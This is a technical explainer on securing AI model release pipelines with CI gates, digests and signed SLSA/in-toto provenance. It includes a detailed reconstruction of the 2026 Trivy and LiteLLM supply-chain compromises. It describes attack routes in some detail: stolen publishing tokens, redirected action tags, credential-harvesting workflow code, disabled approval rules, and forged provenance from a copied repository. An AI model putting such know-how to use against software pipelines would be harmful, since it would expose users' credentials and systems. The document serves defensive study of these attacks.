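# CI security gates and signed provenance attestations for AI artifacts

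## What has to be trusted when an AI model is built and shipped?

Organisations that release AI models usually automate much of the work with a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, the same kind of system that tests and publishes ordinary software. The pipeline fetches code and data, starts the training or packaging jobs and often uploads the result. Security engineers have two tools for protecting this process. A security gate is a pass-fail check inside the pipeline, such as a malware scan, that can stop a model or software package from moving on. A signed provenance attestation is a machine-readable record of where and how a build system produced a specific file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change to the record.

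A CI security gate can stop a bad model from leaving the producer, but outsiders have little more than the producer's word that the check ran. A signed attestation provides evidence that can travel with the model file, and anyone who receives the file can verify the attestation. It doesn't block anything until somebody compares it with a policy. A team can easily have one without the other, for example by scanning every model but publishing no record of the scans, or by signing flawless provenance for a model it never tested.

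Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that producers rarely bind their scan results and training data claims cryptographically to the artifacts they describe (an artifact is any file or set of files that a pipeline produces or uses). Ordinary software has the same weakness. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification of security levels and attestation formats, exists partly because code can change after a scan. A clean scan therefore does not show that the code a user runs is the code that was scanned.

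### The parts of a release

Suppose a team wants to customize an open-weight language model, one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The base model has 8 billion weights. Updating all of them takes a lot of compute, so the team freezes them and trains an adapter, a small correction to some of the weight matrices. In the common LoRA method (low-rank adaptation), the correction to a matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, times a fixed scale s. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

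The team then merges the adapter into the base by replacing each corrected W with W + sBA. It saves the result at two bytes per number, which gives about 16 GB of weights. The team packs these into a container image, a bundle that also holds the serving software and the system files that software needs. It then publishes the weights on a model hub such as Hugging Face and the image in a container registry.

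The 16 GB of merged weights are the hardest part of this release to examine. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts and container images, from trained ones, such as weights and adapters. A reader can, at least in principle, work out what a script does from its contents, but nobody can do that with 8 billion numbers. If the team had shipped the adapter separately, users would also have had to make sure they loaded it on the exact base version it belongs to, because its behaviour on any other version is undefined and no package tool enforces the match. Merging the adapter into the base model removes that problem, but nothing in the merged weights themselves marks which base model they came from.

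Several much smaller files ship with the weights. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, and its vocabulary has to match the weights. The chat template wraps each user message in markers that the model learned in training, and it can also insert instructions. Configuration files hold the settings that software uses to assemble the network and generate text.

An attacker who can edit these files may not need to touch the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation as a supply-chain risk, since an altered tokenizer can change how the model splits up dangerous strings. It also lists custom code in a model repository that runs when somebody loads the model. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), existing provenance tools document datasets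 and model files but not the text templates that govern behaviour at run time.

The files a user downloads depend on the fine-tuning dataset, whatever data the base model's developer used, the software packages in the training environment, and the container images in which the jobs ran. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has drawn up a voluntary list of what a software bill of materials (an ingredient list for software) should contain for an AI system. The list includes the model's producer and lineage, a hash for the model, a hash for each dataset, and the libraries and frameworks needed to run the system. This is a sensible minimum, but the model hash may cover the weights or "other model related artifacts", and the tokenizer appears only as a property to describe. A producer could therefore follow the list by hashing only the weights, and that hash would not reveal changes to the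 tokenizer or template.

### From source and data to a user

The team keeps its training script and pipeline definition in a source repository. When somebody starts the pipeline, it downloads the base model from a hub, the dataset from storage and the packages from a package registry. It trains the adapter, merges it, and runs the tests the team has set as gates. Then it builds the image and uploads everything with credentials stored in the pipeline. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this concentrates a lot of power, since a single CI system may publish packages, export model weights, build images and change what runs in production.

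Google proposed in 2023 that engineers treat model development as ordinary software production. Training is a "build" because it transforms input data into output data, and a dataset is a "dependency" because the build consumes it. The analogy lets model producers reuse software tools. It also fits packaging, where models and software are increasingly handled the same way. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes ModelPack, a specification for laying out weights, tokenizers and metadata as artifacts in a container registry, so that a team can store its weights alongside its container image.

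At the end of the process, a user requests a model from the hub or registry by name, perhaps with a version tag, and receives files. Whoever controls that entry can later point the name to different files, and the user's download command will stay the same. To identify one exact set of files, users need an identifier computed from the bytes themselves.

### Digests, signatures and the people who check them

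That identifier is a digest, a short fixed-length value that a hash function computes from data of practically any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The US standards agency NIST calls its approved hash algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly construct a file that matches a given digest or find two different files with the same digest. Changing even one bit of the team's weights almost certainly changes the digest.

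A digest changes completely even when the team only re-saves the same weights in another file format, so a mismatch shows that the bytes differ but not whether the difference matters. The weights on the hub and the container image also have unrelated digests, even though the image contains the same weights, so checking the image's digest does not verify the upload on the hub.

A digest also needs a trustworthy origin. If the hub supplies both the file and the digest, an intruder on the hub can replace both. A digital signature addresses this with a private key and a matching public key. The producer computes the digest H(file) and signs it with the private key. The recipient recomputes H from the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes the same process in Sigstore, a widely used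 signing system that hashes the file first and then signs the short digest. Hashing still has to read all 16 GB, but signing handles only a few bytes.

According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a digital signature lets the recipient detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signer, and it provides evidence that can convince a third party who signed. This depends on the recipient having the right public key and on nobody having stolen the private key.

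New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and the cyber agencies of seven other countries note in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) that hashes and signatures verify a dataset only against its source, so they miss any change made before publication. Likewise, if an attacker alters a model's training data before the team signs the weights, the signature is still valid. A signature alone also doesn't show whether the signer means, for example, "we made this" or "this passed our tests", so the signer and recipient have to agree on the meaning. An attestation is a signed statement that contains both the claim and the artifact's digest.

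SLSA names three roles. The producer creates the software and provides it to others, and the consumer uses it. The verifier inspects the provenance to decide whether the artifact is authentic, and may be the consumer, a package registry or a company's intake system for outside software. One organisation often fills several roles. The team in the example produces the fine-tuned model but consumes the base model and every package in its training environment, and it passes on whatever it failed to verify to the consumers of its own model. The term "producer" can be ambiguous for a model. The G7 list allows several names in that field, for the companies behind pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning.

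Under SLSA, a team needs signed evidence even if it has locked down its systems so that only the pipeline can write to the registry and only reviewed code reaches the pipeline. According to the specification, such access rules are almost impossible to get right and keep right, because permissions pile up and people end up with access that nobody meant them to have. SLSA therefore keeps access control as one layer of defence and adds an explicit attestation, so that a person with accidental write access to the registry still cannot pass off a substitute file as the pipeline's output.

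### Where an attacker can get in

SLSA's threat model labels nine points along this path with letters and adds dependencies as a tenth case. The table's known cases come from SLSA and all involve ordinary software. The last column applies each point to the 8-billion-parameter release.

| Point | Known case | In the example release |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, sold as anti-spyware, was itself malicious | The team deliberately trains in a hidden behaviour |
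| B. Authoring and review | A SushiSwap contractor pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency | A colleague adds examples to the training script and nobody reviews the change |
| C. Source code management | An attacker broke into PHP's git server and inserted two commits | An intruder on the repository server edits the script |
| D. Build settings | The publisher of The Great Suspender shipped software not built from its stated source | Someone runs the right pipeline with a different base model |
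| E. Build process | An implant on SolarWinds' build platform altered each build | Malware on the training machine alters the weights before the save |
| F. Publication | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious Codecov file | A thief with the team's hub password uploads other weights |
| G. Distribution | A researcher ran package mirrors that could have served malicious files | A mirror serves altered weights under the right name |
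| H. Selection | An attacker uploaded a package with a name close to Browserify's | A user downloads from a look-alike account |
| I. Usage | Attackers can exploit default credentials that nobody changed | A user switches off the setting that blocks code in model files |
| Dependencies | An attacker published a malicious version of a package that event-stream used | A library in the training environment tampers with the merge |

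SLSA focuses on tampering between the source and the consumer, roughly threats B to G. It does not directly address a malicious producer, a look-alike name or careless use. The current version, 1.2, also does not explicitly address dependency threats; its advice is to apply the specification to each dependency in turn.

That omission is tolerable for ordinary software, because people wrote or reviewed the source code that determines much of what a program does, but it is more serious for the team's model. In Google's analogy, the dataset and the base weights are both dependencies, so nearly everything that determines the model's behaviour falls in the row for which SLSA currently requires least. Google conceded in its proposal that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

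The software dependencies alone are numerous. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects used to build and run AI systems, and found 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in a total of 11,508 packages. The stack covers stages from data collection to monitoring, so a single fine-tuning job would use only part of it. But one compromised package can be enough to harm users. Early in 2026, attackers exploited a compromised dependency in the CI pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials and SSH keys from its users.

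There is also some evidence about how developers use the models they download. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged, for instance because their file format lets code run when the model is loaded. They found 3,757 of these models in use in at least one open-source project, at more than 21,000 places in the code. They extracted recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files that referred to flagged models, and no pattern included a provenance check. Developers accepted the loading library's permissive defaults or turned its protections off.

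The method picks out frequent patterns, so it would miss a handful of careful projects. It also cannot detect checks that a company runs on its own servers before the model reaches the application. The result is still a poor sign for any scheme that relies on application developers to verify models.

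## What does a security gate decide, and what remains of the decision?

Because so few checks happen at the user's end, a lot depends on those that producers run before release, most of which are gates in the CI pipeline. A gate can be good at blocking a faulty file, but it records little, and usually nothing that identifies the file users later download.

### From a trigger to a blocked release

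A gate is triggered when somebody saves a set of changes to the source repository (a commit), asks to merge a branch or requests a release. The CI platform then starts a job on a machine called a runner. The job fetches the code, installs a tool such as a scanner and runs it. When the tool finishes, it returns an exit code, which by convention is 0 for success and any other number for failure. The platform converts this code into a status and attaches it to the commit. A separate rule in the repository's settings blocks the merge or the release unless certain named statuses show success.

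This chain can break even if the scanner works correctly. Trivy, a popular open-source vulnerability scanner, exits with 0 by default even when it finds vulnerabilities. Unless a team changes that setting, Trivy reports vulnerabilities without failing the job. CI platforms also let a team mark a job as allowed to fail, and a failed status check blocks nothing unless a rule requires that check to pass.

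Skipped jobs are a less obvious problem because GitHub reports a job as successful when a condition in the pipeline definition skips it. The merge can then go ahead even if the rule requires that job, so a green status can mean either that the scan passed or that it never ran. If a filter on file paths keeps the whole workflow from starting, the status stays pending and the merge is blocked. Anyone with write access to the repository can also set a status through GitHub's API without running anything, unless an administrator has tied the required status to one app.

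### The gates in an AI pipeline

A team that releases a fine-tuned model might use the following gates.

| Gate | What the tool reads | Typical reason to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency scan | The packages that the build installs | A package has a known serious vulnerability |
| Secret scan | Source files and their history | Somebody has committed a password or access token |
| Code scan | Training, merging and serving scripts | A script passes untrusted input to a system command |
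| Model-file scan | The saved weights and the files beside them | Loading the file would run hidden code |
| Licence check | The terms of the base model, data and packages | The base model's licence forbids the planned use |
| Evaluation threshold | The model's answers to test questions | The score is below a fixed minimum |

The first three come from ordinary software development and never open the weights. The team with the 8-billion-parameter model could finish all three before training starts. A model-file scan does open the weights, but it mainly looks for executable code and can miss some of it. Of the six, only the evaluation examines the model's behavior.

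A gate on evaluation scores is also the noisiest. Suppose the team requires 80% correct answers on 500 questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model would answer 78% of the whole pool correctly. The model should fail, but it will pass by chance about 15% of the time. If someone reruns a failed job up to two times with fresh questions, the chance of a pass rises to nearly 40%. A commit that passes this way gets the same green status as one that passed comfortably on the first try.

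### The file that passed and the file that shipped

The gate leaves only a status and a log, both on the producer's CI platform. GitHub keeps logs for 90 days by default, but people may use a model for years. Outsiders normally can't see a private repository's logs.

Keeping the log longer would still not establish what passed, because the status belongs to a commit. In the example, the team's commit contains the training script and the pipeline definition, but the 16 GB of merged weights never enter the repository, so the passing status applies only to the script and the definition.

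Suppose the pipeline merges the adapter at 10:00 and saves the weights in shared storage as "model-final". The scan and evaluation jobs read that file and pass at 11:00. At 11:30 a colleague testing a newer adapter runs the merge script by hand and overwrites "model-final". At noon the publishing job finds passing statuses on the commit and uploads the new file. The gates all worked as designed, but none of them checked the published weights. An attacker with write access to the storage could make the same swap on purpose.

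The container image can differ from what was scanned even if nobody overwrites anything. If the image build is set to install the newest version of a package, it may install one released after the dependency scan finished.

A commit doesn't identify a single artifact, because several can be built from it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), published after attackers tampered with the library's package, lists SHA-256 digests for past releases next to the commit behind each one. For version 1.82.3, the same commit appears beside one Python package and two container images, all with different digests. If a gate records only that the commit passed, the record could refer to any of the three.

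A small change to the pipeline lets a team confirm that it shipped the file it scanned. The scan job computes the file's digest and passes it to the publishing job, which recomputes the digest and stops if the two differ. Users can confirm the match only if the team also signs the scan result together with the digest and publishes both.

Many teams have no outside users to convince. A company may train a model and run it only on its own servers, with the same few engineers in charge of the pipeline, storage and deployment. Gates are worth using there because many scanners are free, finish in minutes, and catch common mistakes, such as a leaked password or a library with a known vulnerability, while they are still easy to fix. A signed provenance record doesn't catch these mistakes, because it documents how the team built a release whether or not the release contains a leaked password.

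SLSA describes use within a single organisation as the easiest case, because nobody has to transfer trust between organisations. It still recommends attestations there, for instance so a small company can confirm that the code in production is the code it tested and reviewed. But if the company restricts who can write to its storage and compares digests before deployment, gates may well be enough.

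That judgement depends on the gates being harmless. A scanner is third-party software, and CI jobs often run it with access to the credentials used to publish releases.

### How a scanner turned against the projects that used it

LiteLLM lost control of its releases in March 2026, most probably through one of its own security checks. The problem started at Trivy, the scanner LiteLLM used.

CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), a reconstruction by a security company, dates the first theft to 27 February. A workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository used the trigger `pull_request_target`, which can give a job access to the repository's secrets when an outsider proposes a change. An intruder exploited this to steal credentials for Trivy's automation. On 1 March the maintainers revoked the credentials they knew about, but they missed at least one token, which was used in malicious activity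 on 19 March.

On that day a group called TeamPCP published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, it went out as GitHub downloads and container images. The attackers also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of `trivy-action`, which packages Trivy for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. A project that requested a version by one of those tags could now receive malware.

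The attackers changed only workflow files in the repository for the Trivy scanner. A fake version of a standard build step then added the backdoor while the release was building. The backdoor's source code never entered the repository, so a scan of Trivy's source would not have found it.

In the compromised workflow, CloudSEK found a block of 105 malicious lines that ran before the real scan. On GitHub-hosted runners, it searched the memory of running processes for access tokens. On self-hosted runners, it also looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials and several other kinds of secret. Then it launched Trivy as usual, so the job could complete its security check and pass.

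LiteLLM's pipeline was badly exposed to this kind of attack. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the written version of a public briefing by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses. All CI steps shared one environment. That environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI (the Python Package Index, the main public registry for Python packages) and to container registries. The scan job installed Trivy without fixing its version. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets in scope for the scan job, including the PyPI password, although a vulnerability scan needs hardly any of them.

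### Two releases that no gate saw

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI with stolen credentials. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither upload went through LiteLLM's release pipeline or had a matching version tag on GitHub. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. A gate that checked this source would have correctly passed it, but the result would not have applied to the package users were installing.

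The malware in 1.82.7 was in the module for LiteLLM's proxy server and ran only when a program loaded that module. In 1.82.8 the attackers added a `.pth` file, which Python processes each time it starts, so the malware ran in every Python program in the affected installation. It gathered passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address unrelated to the project.

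Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) explains why the usual integrity check did not detect the malicious file. The Python installer, pip, can compare a downloaded file's hash with an expected hash. The attackers had uploaded the file with valid credentials, so PyPI listed its hash and the comparison succeeded.

A bug exposed the malware when the `.pth` file started a second Python process, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. The machine belonged to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who was testing a plugin that had pulled in LiteLLM automatically. McMahon traced the crash to the package, and a public warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. About an hour later, the attackers closed the warning from the chief executive's GitHub account. They also flooded it with comments such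 as "Thanks, that helped!" from other stolen accounts. Boost Security later classed 293 of the 334 comments as noise.

### Where the accounts disagree

Snyk says the publishing token was stolen in a GitHub Actions runner on 24 March. LiteLLM says everything ran on CircleCI, a different CI service. Boost Security found the scan job in LiteLLM's CircleCI configuration and no use of `trivy-action` in its GitHub workflows. The evidence clearly favors CircleCI as the site of the theft.

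Nobody has established the date of the theft, which could have happened at any point between the malicious Trivy release on 19 March and the uploads on 24 March. Snyk's article reports that the attackers registered `models.litellm.cloud` on 23 March. They would have had little reason to do that unless they already had access to LiteLLM or expected it soon, so a theft before 24 March seems more likely.

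How the token leaked is less certain than most accounts suggest. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the leak to an exploited Trivy dependency, and Dholakia and Jaff say this was also their understanding at the time. But in the logs of LiteLLM's scan job from 19 to 24 March, every run Boost Security sampled had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. The malicious version may have arrived as a GitHub download or a container image, in another CI job or on a developer's laptop. Snyk notes that encryption keys in the Trivy and LiteLLM malware match, which is good evidence that a single group was behind both attacks but doesn't show how the token leaked. CloudSEK noted that, as of August, nobody had published the CI job, the token or the PyPI login that would establish the full route.

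Figures for how long the packages were available differ by more than a factor of three. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and Snyk gives roughly three hours. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, cited Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. The best figure is PyPI's 2 hours and 32 minutes, measured from upload to quarantine, because PyPI quarantined the packages itself. It received its first malware report 79 minutes after the upload, so it could hardly have responded to a report within 40 minutes.

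Over that longer window, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installs a minute, and PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installs were fetching the newest version. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one automated system can install the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the affected module.

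Ordinary precautions protected some users. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build pins the version of each dependency. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. Both malicious versions were gone long before a three-day cooldown would have ended. A cooldown is also a gate, applied by the user installing the package, and it needs no signatures. However, it depends on other people installing early and noticing problems, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception.

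The same campaign reached far beyond LiteLLM. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of 118,829 data dumps from CI runners, tied to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK warns against treating such exposure figures as counts of confirmed thefts. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that in August Australian authorities arrested two men over the attacks and charged them with a combined 14 offences.

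### Why SLSA doesn't trust the settings

LiteLLM's users had been inferring that each new version on PyPI came from the project's own pipeline, because the project normally tested and released its code there. One of SLSA's guiding principles, "Prefer attestations over inferences", calls for verifiers to require an explicit attestation of how an artifact was produced, and not to deduce its safety from a platform's configuration. A perfect configuration could in theory leave only one path from source to release, but SLSA notes that access settings rarely stay right for long.

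The March attack exploited a stored token that let anyone who held it publish. PyPI advises projects to replace such tokens with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a designated CI workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived token. Trusted Publishing also supports attestations, so users can notice when a release did not come from the project's usual workflow. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. Its earlier genuine releases had no attestations, so their absence from version 1.82.7 could not have alerted anyone.

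It also made the clean-up laborious. To check whether earlier releases were safe, the maintainers downloaded 20 Python packages and 20 container images, computed their digests, searched them for traces of the malware and compared their contents with the corresponding commits. Signed provenance would have recorded each digest and its source commit at build time. The maintainers would still have wanted to look for malware, but they would not have had to work out afterwards which commit each file came from.

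According to the notes for LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, the project paused releases for a week and rebuilt its pipeline from scratch. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes scans that run in isolated environments and a release process in a separate repository, further from the tests and harder for an attacker to reach. These changes, which are mostly settings, are sensible and directly address the weaknesses that the March attack exposed.

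On 21 October 2026 an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, this time through the official pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that somebody had accidentally committed to a public repository in May. LiteLLM's staff spotted the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October the attacker used it to get into an internal tool, where they found an access token for the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. From there they also stole two engineers' tokens.

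The repository that controlled releases had strict approval rules. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release process fetch its package from a malicious repository, but could not get approval to merge it. They then turned off the restrictions with the owner's token and pushed the change.

A release also normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

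This second attack also shows a limit of signatures. In March, if LiteLLM had been providing evidence from its pipeline, users who required that evidence could have rejected the malicious packages. In October, as LiteLLM acknowledged, its own pipeline built and signed the malicious release.

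## What does a signed provenance attestation say, and how is it checked?

Users would have needed signed records for the genuine LiteLLM releases, and a rule about what those records should contain, to reject the malicious packages of March 2026 on the evidence. SLSA, GitHub and PyPI all use a record format from in-toto, an open framework for documenting how software is made. The in-toto specification describes an attestation as authenticated metadata about one or more artifacts, intended for automated policy engines. Every field needs a fixed name and meaning because a program compares the record field by field with expected values.

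### From a claim to a signed envelope

The predicate contains the claim, such as a build record, a list of components or a test result, and a statement wraps the predicate. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the statement's `subject` field lists the artifacts the claim applies to, each with a digest, and its `predicateType` field identifies the kind of claim. If someone copies a good statement and places it beside a bad file, the file's digest will not match the one in the statement.

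A statement has no signature of its own. The signer puts it in an envelope, using a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The envelope's `payload` field holds the statement, encoded as plain text characters. The `payloadType` field gives the kind of content, which for in-toto is always `application/vnd.in-toto+json`, as Google Cloud's *Class InTotoStatement (2.95.0)* specifies. The `signatures` field holds one or more signatures, and each covers both the type and the payload. To produce one, the signer first builds a single string:

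```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json N statement
```

The number 28 is the length of the type in bytes, and N is the length of the statement. Because the lengths are signed, an attacker cannot move characters between the fields without breaking the signature. Including the type prevents anyone from passing the statement off as another kind of signed document. The signature also covers the exact bytes of the statement, so a verifier can check the signature before interpreting the content.

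One artifact can have several attestations, such as provenance from the build platform and a scan result from a security team. The in-toto format has another layer, the bundle, for grouping them.

### The record for one container image

SLSA defines the predicate for builds. Suppose the team with the 8-billion-parameter model builds its container image on a hosted CI platform, which then produces the statement below. Digests are shortened, and addresses omit their web prefix.

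```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "registry.example/team/assistant",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "ci.example/container-build/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "source": "git.example/team/assistant",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v1.4",
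        "workflow": "release.yml",
        "weights": "model-final"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "git.example/team/assistant",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "4b1e..." } },
        { "uri": "storage.example/model-final",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c07a..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "ci.example/hosted-builder" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run-8812",
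                    "startedOn": "2026-11-09T12:00:00Z" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `_type` line gives the version of the statement format. The `subject` lines identify the image. Verifiers rely on the digest there, since anyone can give another image the same name. The `predicateType` line marks everything below it as SLSA build provenance, version 1.

The `buildType` line identifies the kind of build, which determines what the parameters mean. In a different kind of build, `ref` or `weights` could mean something else.

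The `externalParameters` field lists the values that whoever starts the build can set: the source repository, the version tag, the workflow file and the name of the weights to pack. An attacker who can start a build can change these, so they need the closest checking. The SLSA schema also has a field for internal parameters, which the platform sets, but the example omits that field.

The `resolvedDependencies` lines list what the build fetched. The first entry gives the exact commit behind the tag v1.4, which is useful because somebody could later move the tag. The second gives the digest of the merged weights. If a colleague overwrites "model-final" after the scan but before the image build, the external parameter stays the same, and this entry contains the new file's digest. The provenance doesn't flag the swap, but a team that kept the digest of the scanned file could detect it by comparing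 the two digests.

That only works if the entry exists. SLSA does not require the list of dependencies to be complete, so a build script could copy 16 GB of weights from shared storage without the weights appearing in the list. An entry also only identifies the weights. Showing how they were trained would require separate provenance for the training job.

The `builder` line names the platform that ran the build. The documentation for in-toto's Go library, *package v1*, describes the builder as the entity trusted to perform the build correctly and fill in the provenance. Every other line in the predicate is therefore only as reliable as the builder. The `metadata` lines identify the run and its starting time. They change with every build, so they are of little use in a policy check, but they help investigators find the right log.

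No single program has all the information in a provenance statement, which VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* describes as a join across several systems. The build tool has evidence of the work it did, the artifact store has the files and their digests, and the CI platform's control system has the authenticated builder and source. A compromised build script could enter a false source, so it matters a lot which system fills in each field. SLSA's higher build levels address this problem.

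### Signing without a permanent key

Somebody also has to hold the private key that signs the envelope. Python developers used to sign packages with PGP, an older system built on personal keys, and PyPI (2024) names the loss or compromise of an individual's key as one of its most common failures. Sigstore avoids the problem by creating a new key for each signing. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the process, which for the team's image would run as follows:

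1. The CI platform issues the job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow it belongs to. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a common standard for proving identity online.
2. The job generates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks that the token is genuine and has not expired. It returns a certificate that binds the public key to the identity in the token.
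4. The job signs the envelope with the private key and can then throw that key away.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signing event.

Trusted Publishing already uses OIDC tokens, so a project that has set it up can add signatures without managing any keys, as Sigstore points out in its announcement of the PyPI feature.

Fulcio's certificates are valid for about ten minutes, so almost everyone who checks a signature does so after the certificate has expired. They need a trusted timestamp, from the log or from a separate timestamping service, as evidence that the signing took place within those ten minutes.

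This arrangement requires everyone to trust Fulcio, which could in principle issue a certificate in the team's name to somebody else. PyPI compares this with HTTPS, where browsers trust certificate authorities to confirm which website owns which key. In both systems, anyone can search a public log of certificates for ones that should not exist. PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if it comes with proof of inclusion in both the certificate log and Rekor. A wrongly issued certificate would therefore leave public evidence, though the team would still have to watch the log for its own name.

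### Checking the record

Before inspecting any provenance, the verifier has to decide which builders to trust. The SLSA specification's verification guide, *Build*, recommends a list that pairs each builder's signing identity with its name and the highest build level the verifier trusts it to meet. This may be lower than the level the builder claims.

If a builder signs with a permanent key, the verifier's list includes that key. With Sigstore there is no permanent key, so the verifier lists a pattern that the identity in the certificate must match, such as one workflow file at any released version.

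A customer who has downloaded the team's container image and its provenance would then go through these checks:

1. Verify the envelope's signature, the certificate behind it and the proof that the log contains it. The identity in the certificate must be on the trusted list.
2. Compute the digest of the downloaded image and compare it with the digest in `subject`.
3. Confirm that `predicateType` is SLSA provenance and not some other kind of claim.
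4. Look up `builder.id` on the trusted list together with the signing identity. If the combination isn't there, SLSA credits the artifact with only its lowest build level, and a strict customer would reject it.
5. Compare the source repository, the build type and the external parameters with the expected values. Reject the image if a parameter is unfamiliar.
6. If it seems worth the effort, repeat the process for the dependencies.

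The verifier has to check the signature first because, until it passes, anyone could have written the payload. Comparing the parameters is designed to stop an attacker who can start builds and upload to the registry but cannot change the source repository or get inside a trusted system. An attacker with more access can produce a record that passes every check.

Checking dependencies soon reaches a practical limit because each one has dependencies of its own, and somewhere down the chain is a compiler that nobody has documented. The SLSA specification acknowledges that verifiers will need exceptions or a rule for when to stop.

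*Verified Builds*, a practical guide to signing, recommends that every verification step and deployment file refer to the image by digest, because someone with write access to the registry can move a tag such as `latest`. A customer who relied on the tag could verify one image and then deploy another. Verification inside the pipeline that produced the artifact can't detect a substitution that happens afterwards. It can reveal a broken signing step before release, so the guide's claim that it proves nothing is a little too strong.

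### Where the expected values come from

The customer can get expected values in several ways. The easiest, known as trust on first use, is to accept the first version, save its provenance, and raise an alarm if a later version's provenance differs. This gives no protection if the first version was malicious, and it raises a false alarm when a project legitimately moves to a new repository.

The producer can also publish the expected values, but then an attacker who takes over the producer's account must not be able to change both the release and the expected values. SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve a change, or asking customers to accept it. The Go programming language solves this more neatly by using the location of the source repository as the package name, so anyone who asks for the package has already specified where it should come from.

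Each artifact has its own provenance, but the expected values are set for the package name. A customer can therefore write one rule for the team's image and apply it to every release, as long as the producer keeps the parameters simple. If each build recorded a list of shell commands as its external parameters, the list would change too often for anyone to know what to expect. SLSA advises keeping the commands in a file in the source repository and recording only the repository.

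Customers, package registries and independent monitors can all check provenance. A registry can verify it when somebody uploads a package, which protects all the registry's users at once, and SLSA recommends this wherever possible. This check doesn't help if an attacker takes over the registry. An independent monitor can check packages continuously and publish the results, but this achieves little unless someone acts on a failure.

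### Why one valid attestation is not enough

GitHub's command-line tool for checking attestations used to accept an artifact with any valid attestation, such as a signed list of its components, even if there was no record of the build. According to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations*, the tool now checks for build provenance unless the user specifies another type of attestation.

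Build provenance can be valid even when it comes from the wrong repository. Suppose an attacker copies the team's repository to their own account on the same CI platform, adds a backdoor and runs the same workflow. The platform issues a genuine token for the attacker's repository, Fulcio issues a certificate, and the log records the signature. The attacker then uses a stolen registry password to replace the team's image with the backdoored one and attaches the provenance.

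The signature on this image is valid, the digest matches, the predicate is SLSA provenance and the builder is on the trusted list. Only the `source` line is wrong. A customer who accepts any valid provenance from a trusted builder will install the backdoor.

Suppose instead that the attacker has stolen a colleague's account that can start builds but cannot change the source code. The attacker runs the official workflow and sets `weights` to the name of a file they have prepared. This time the source repository is also correct, and only the value of `weights` differs from what the customer should expect. A policy that checks the repository but ignores the other parameters will miss the attack.

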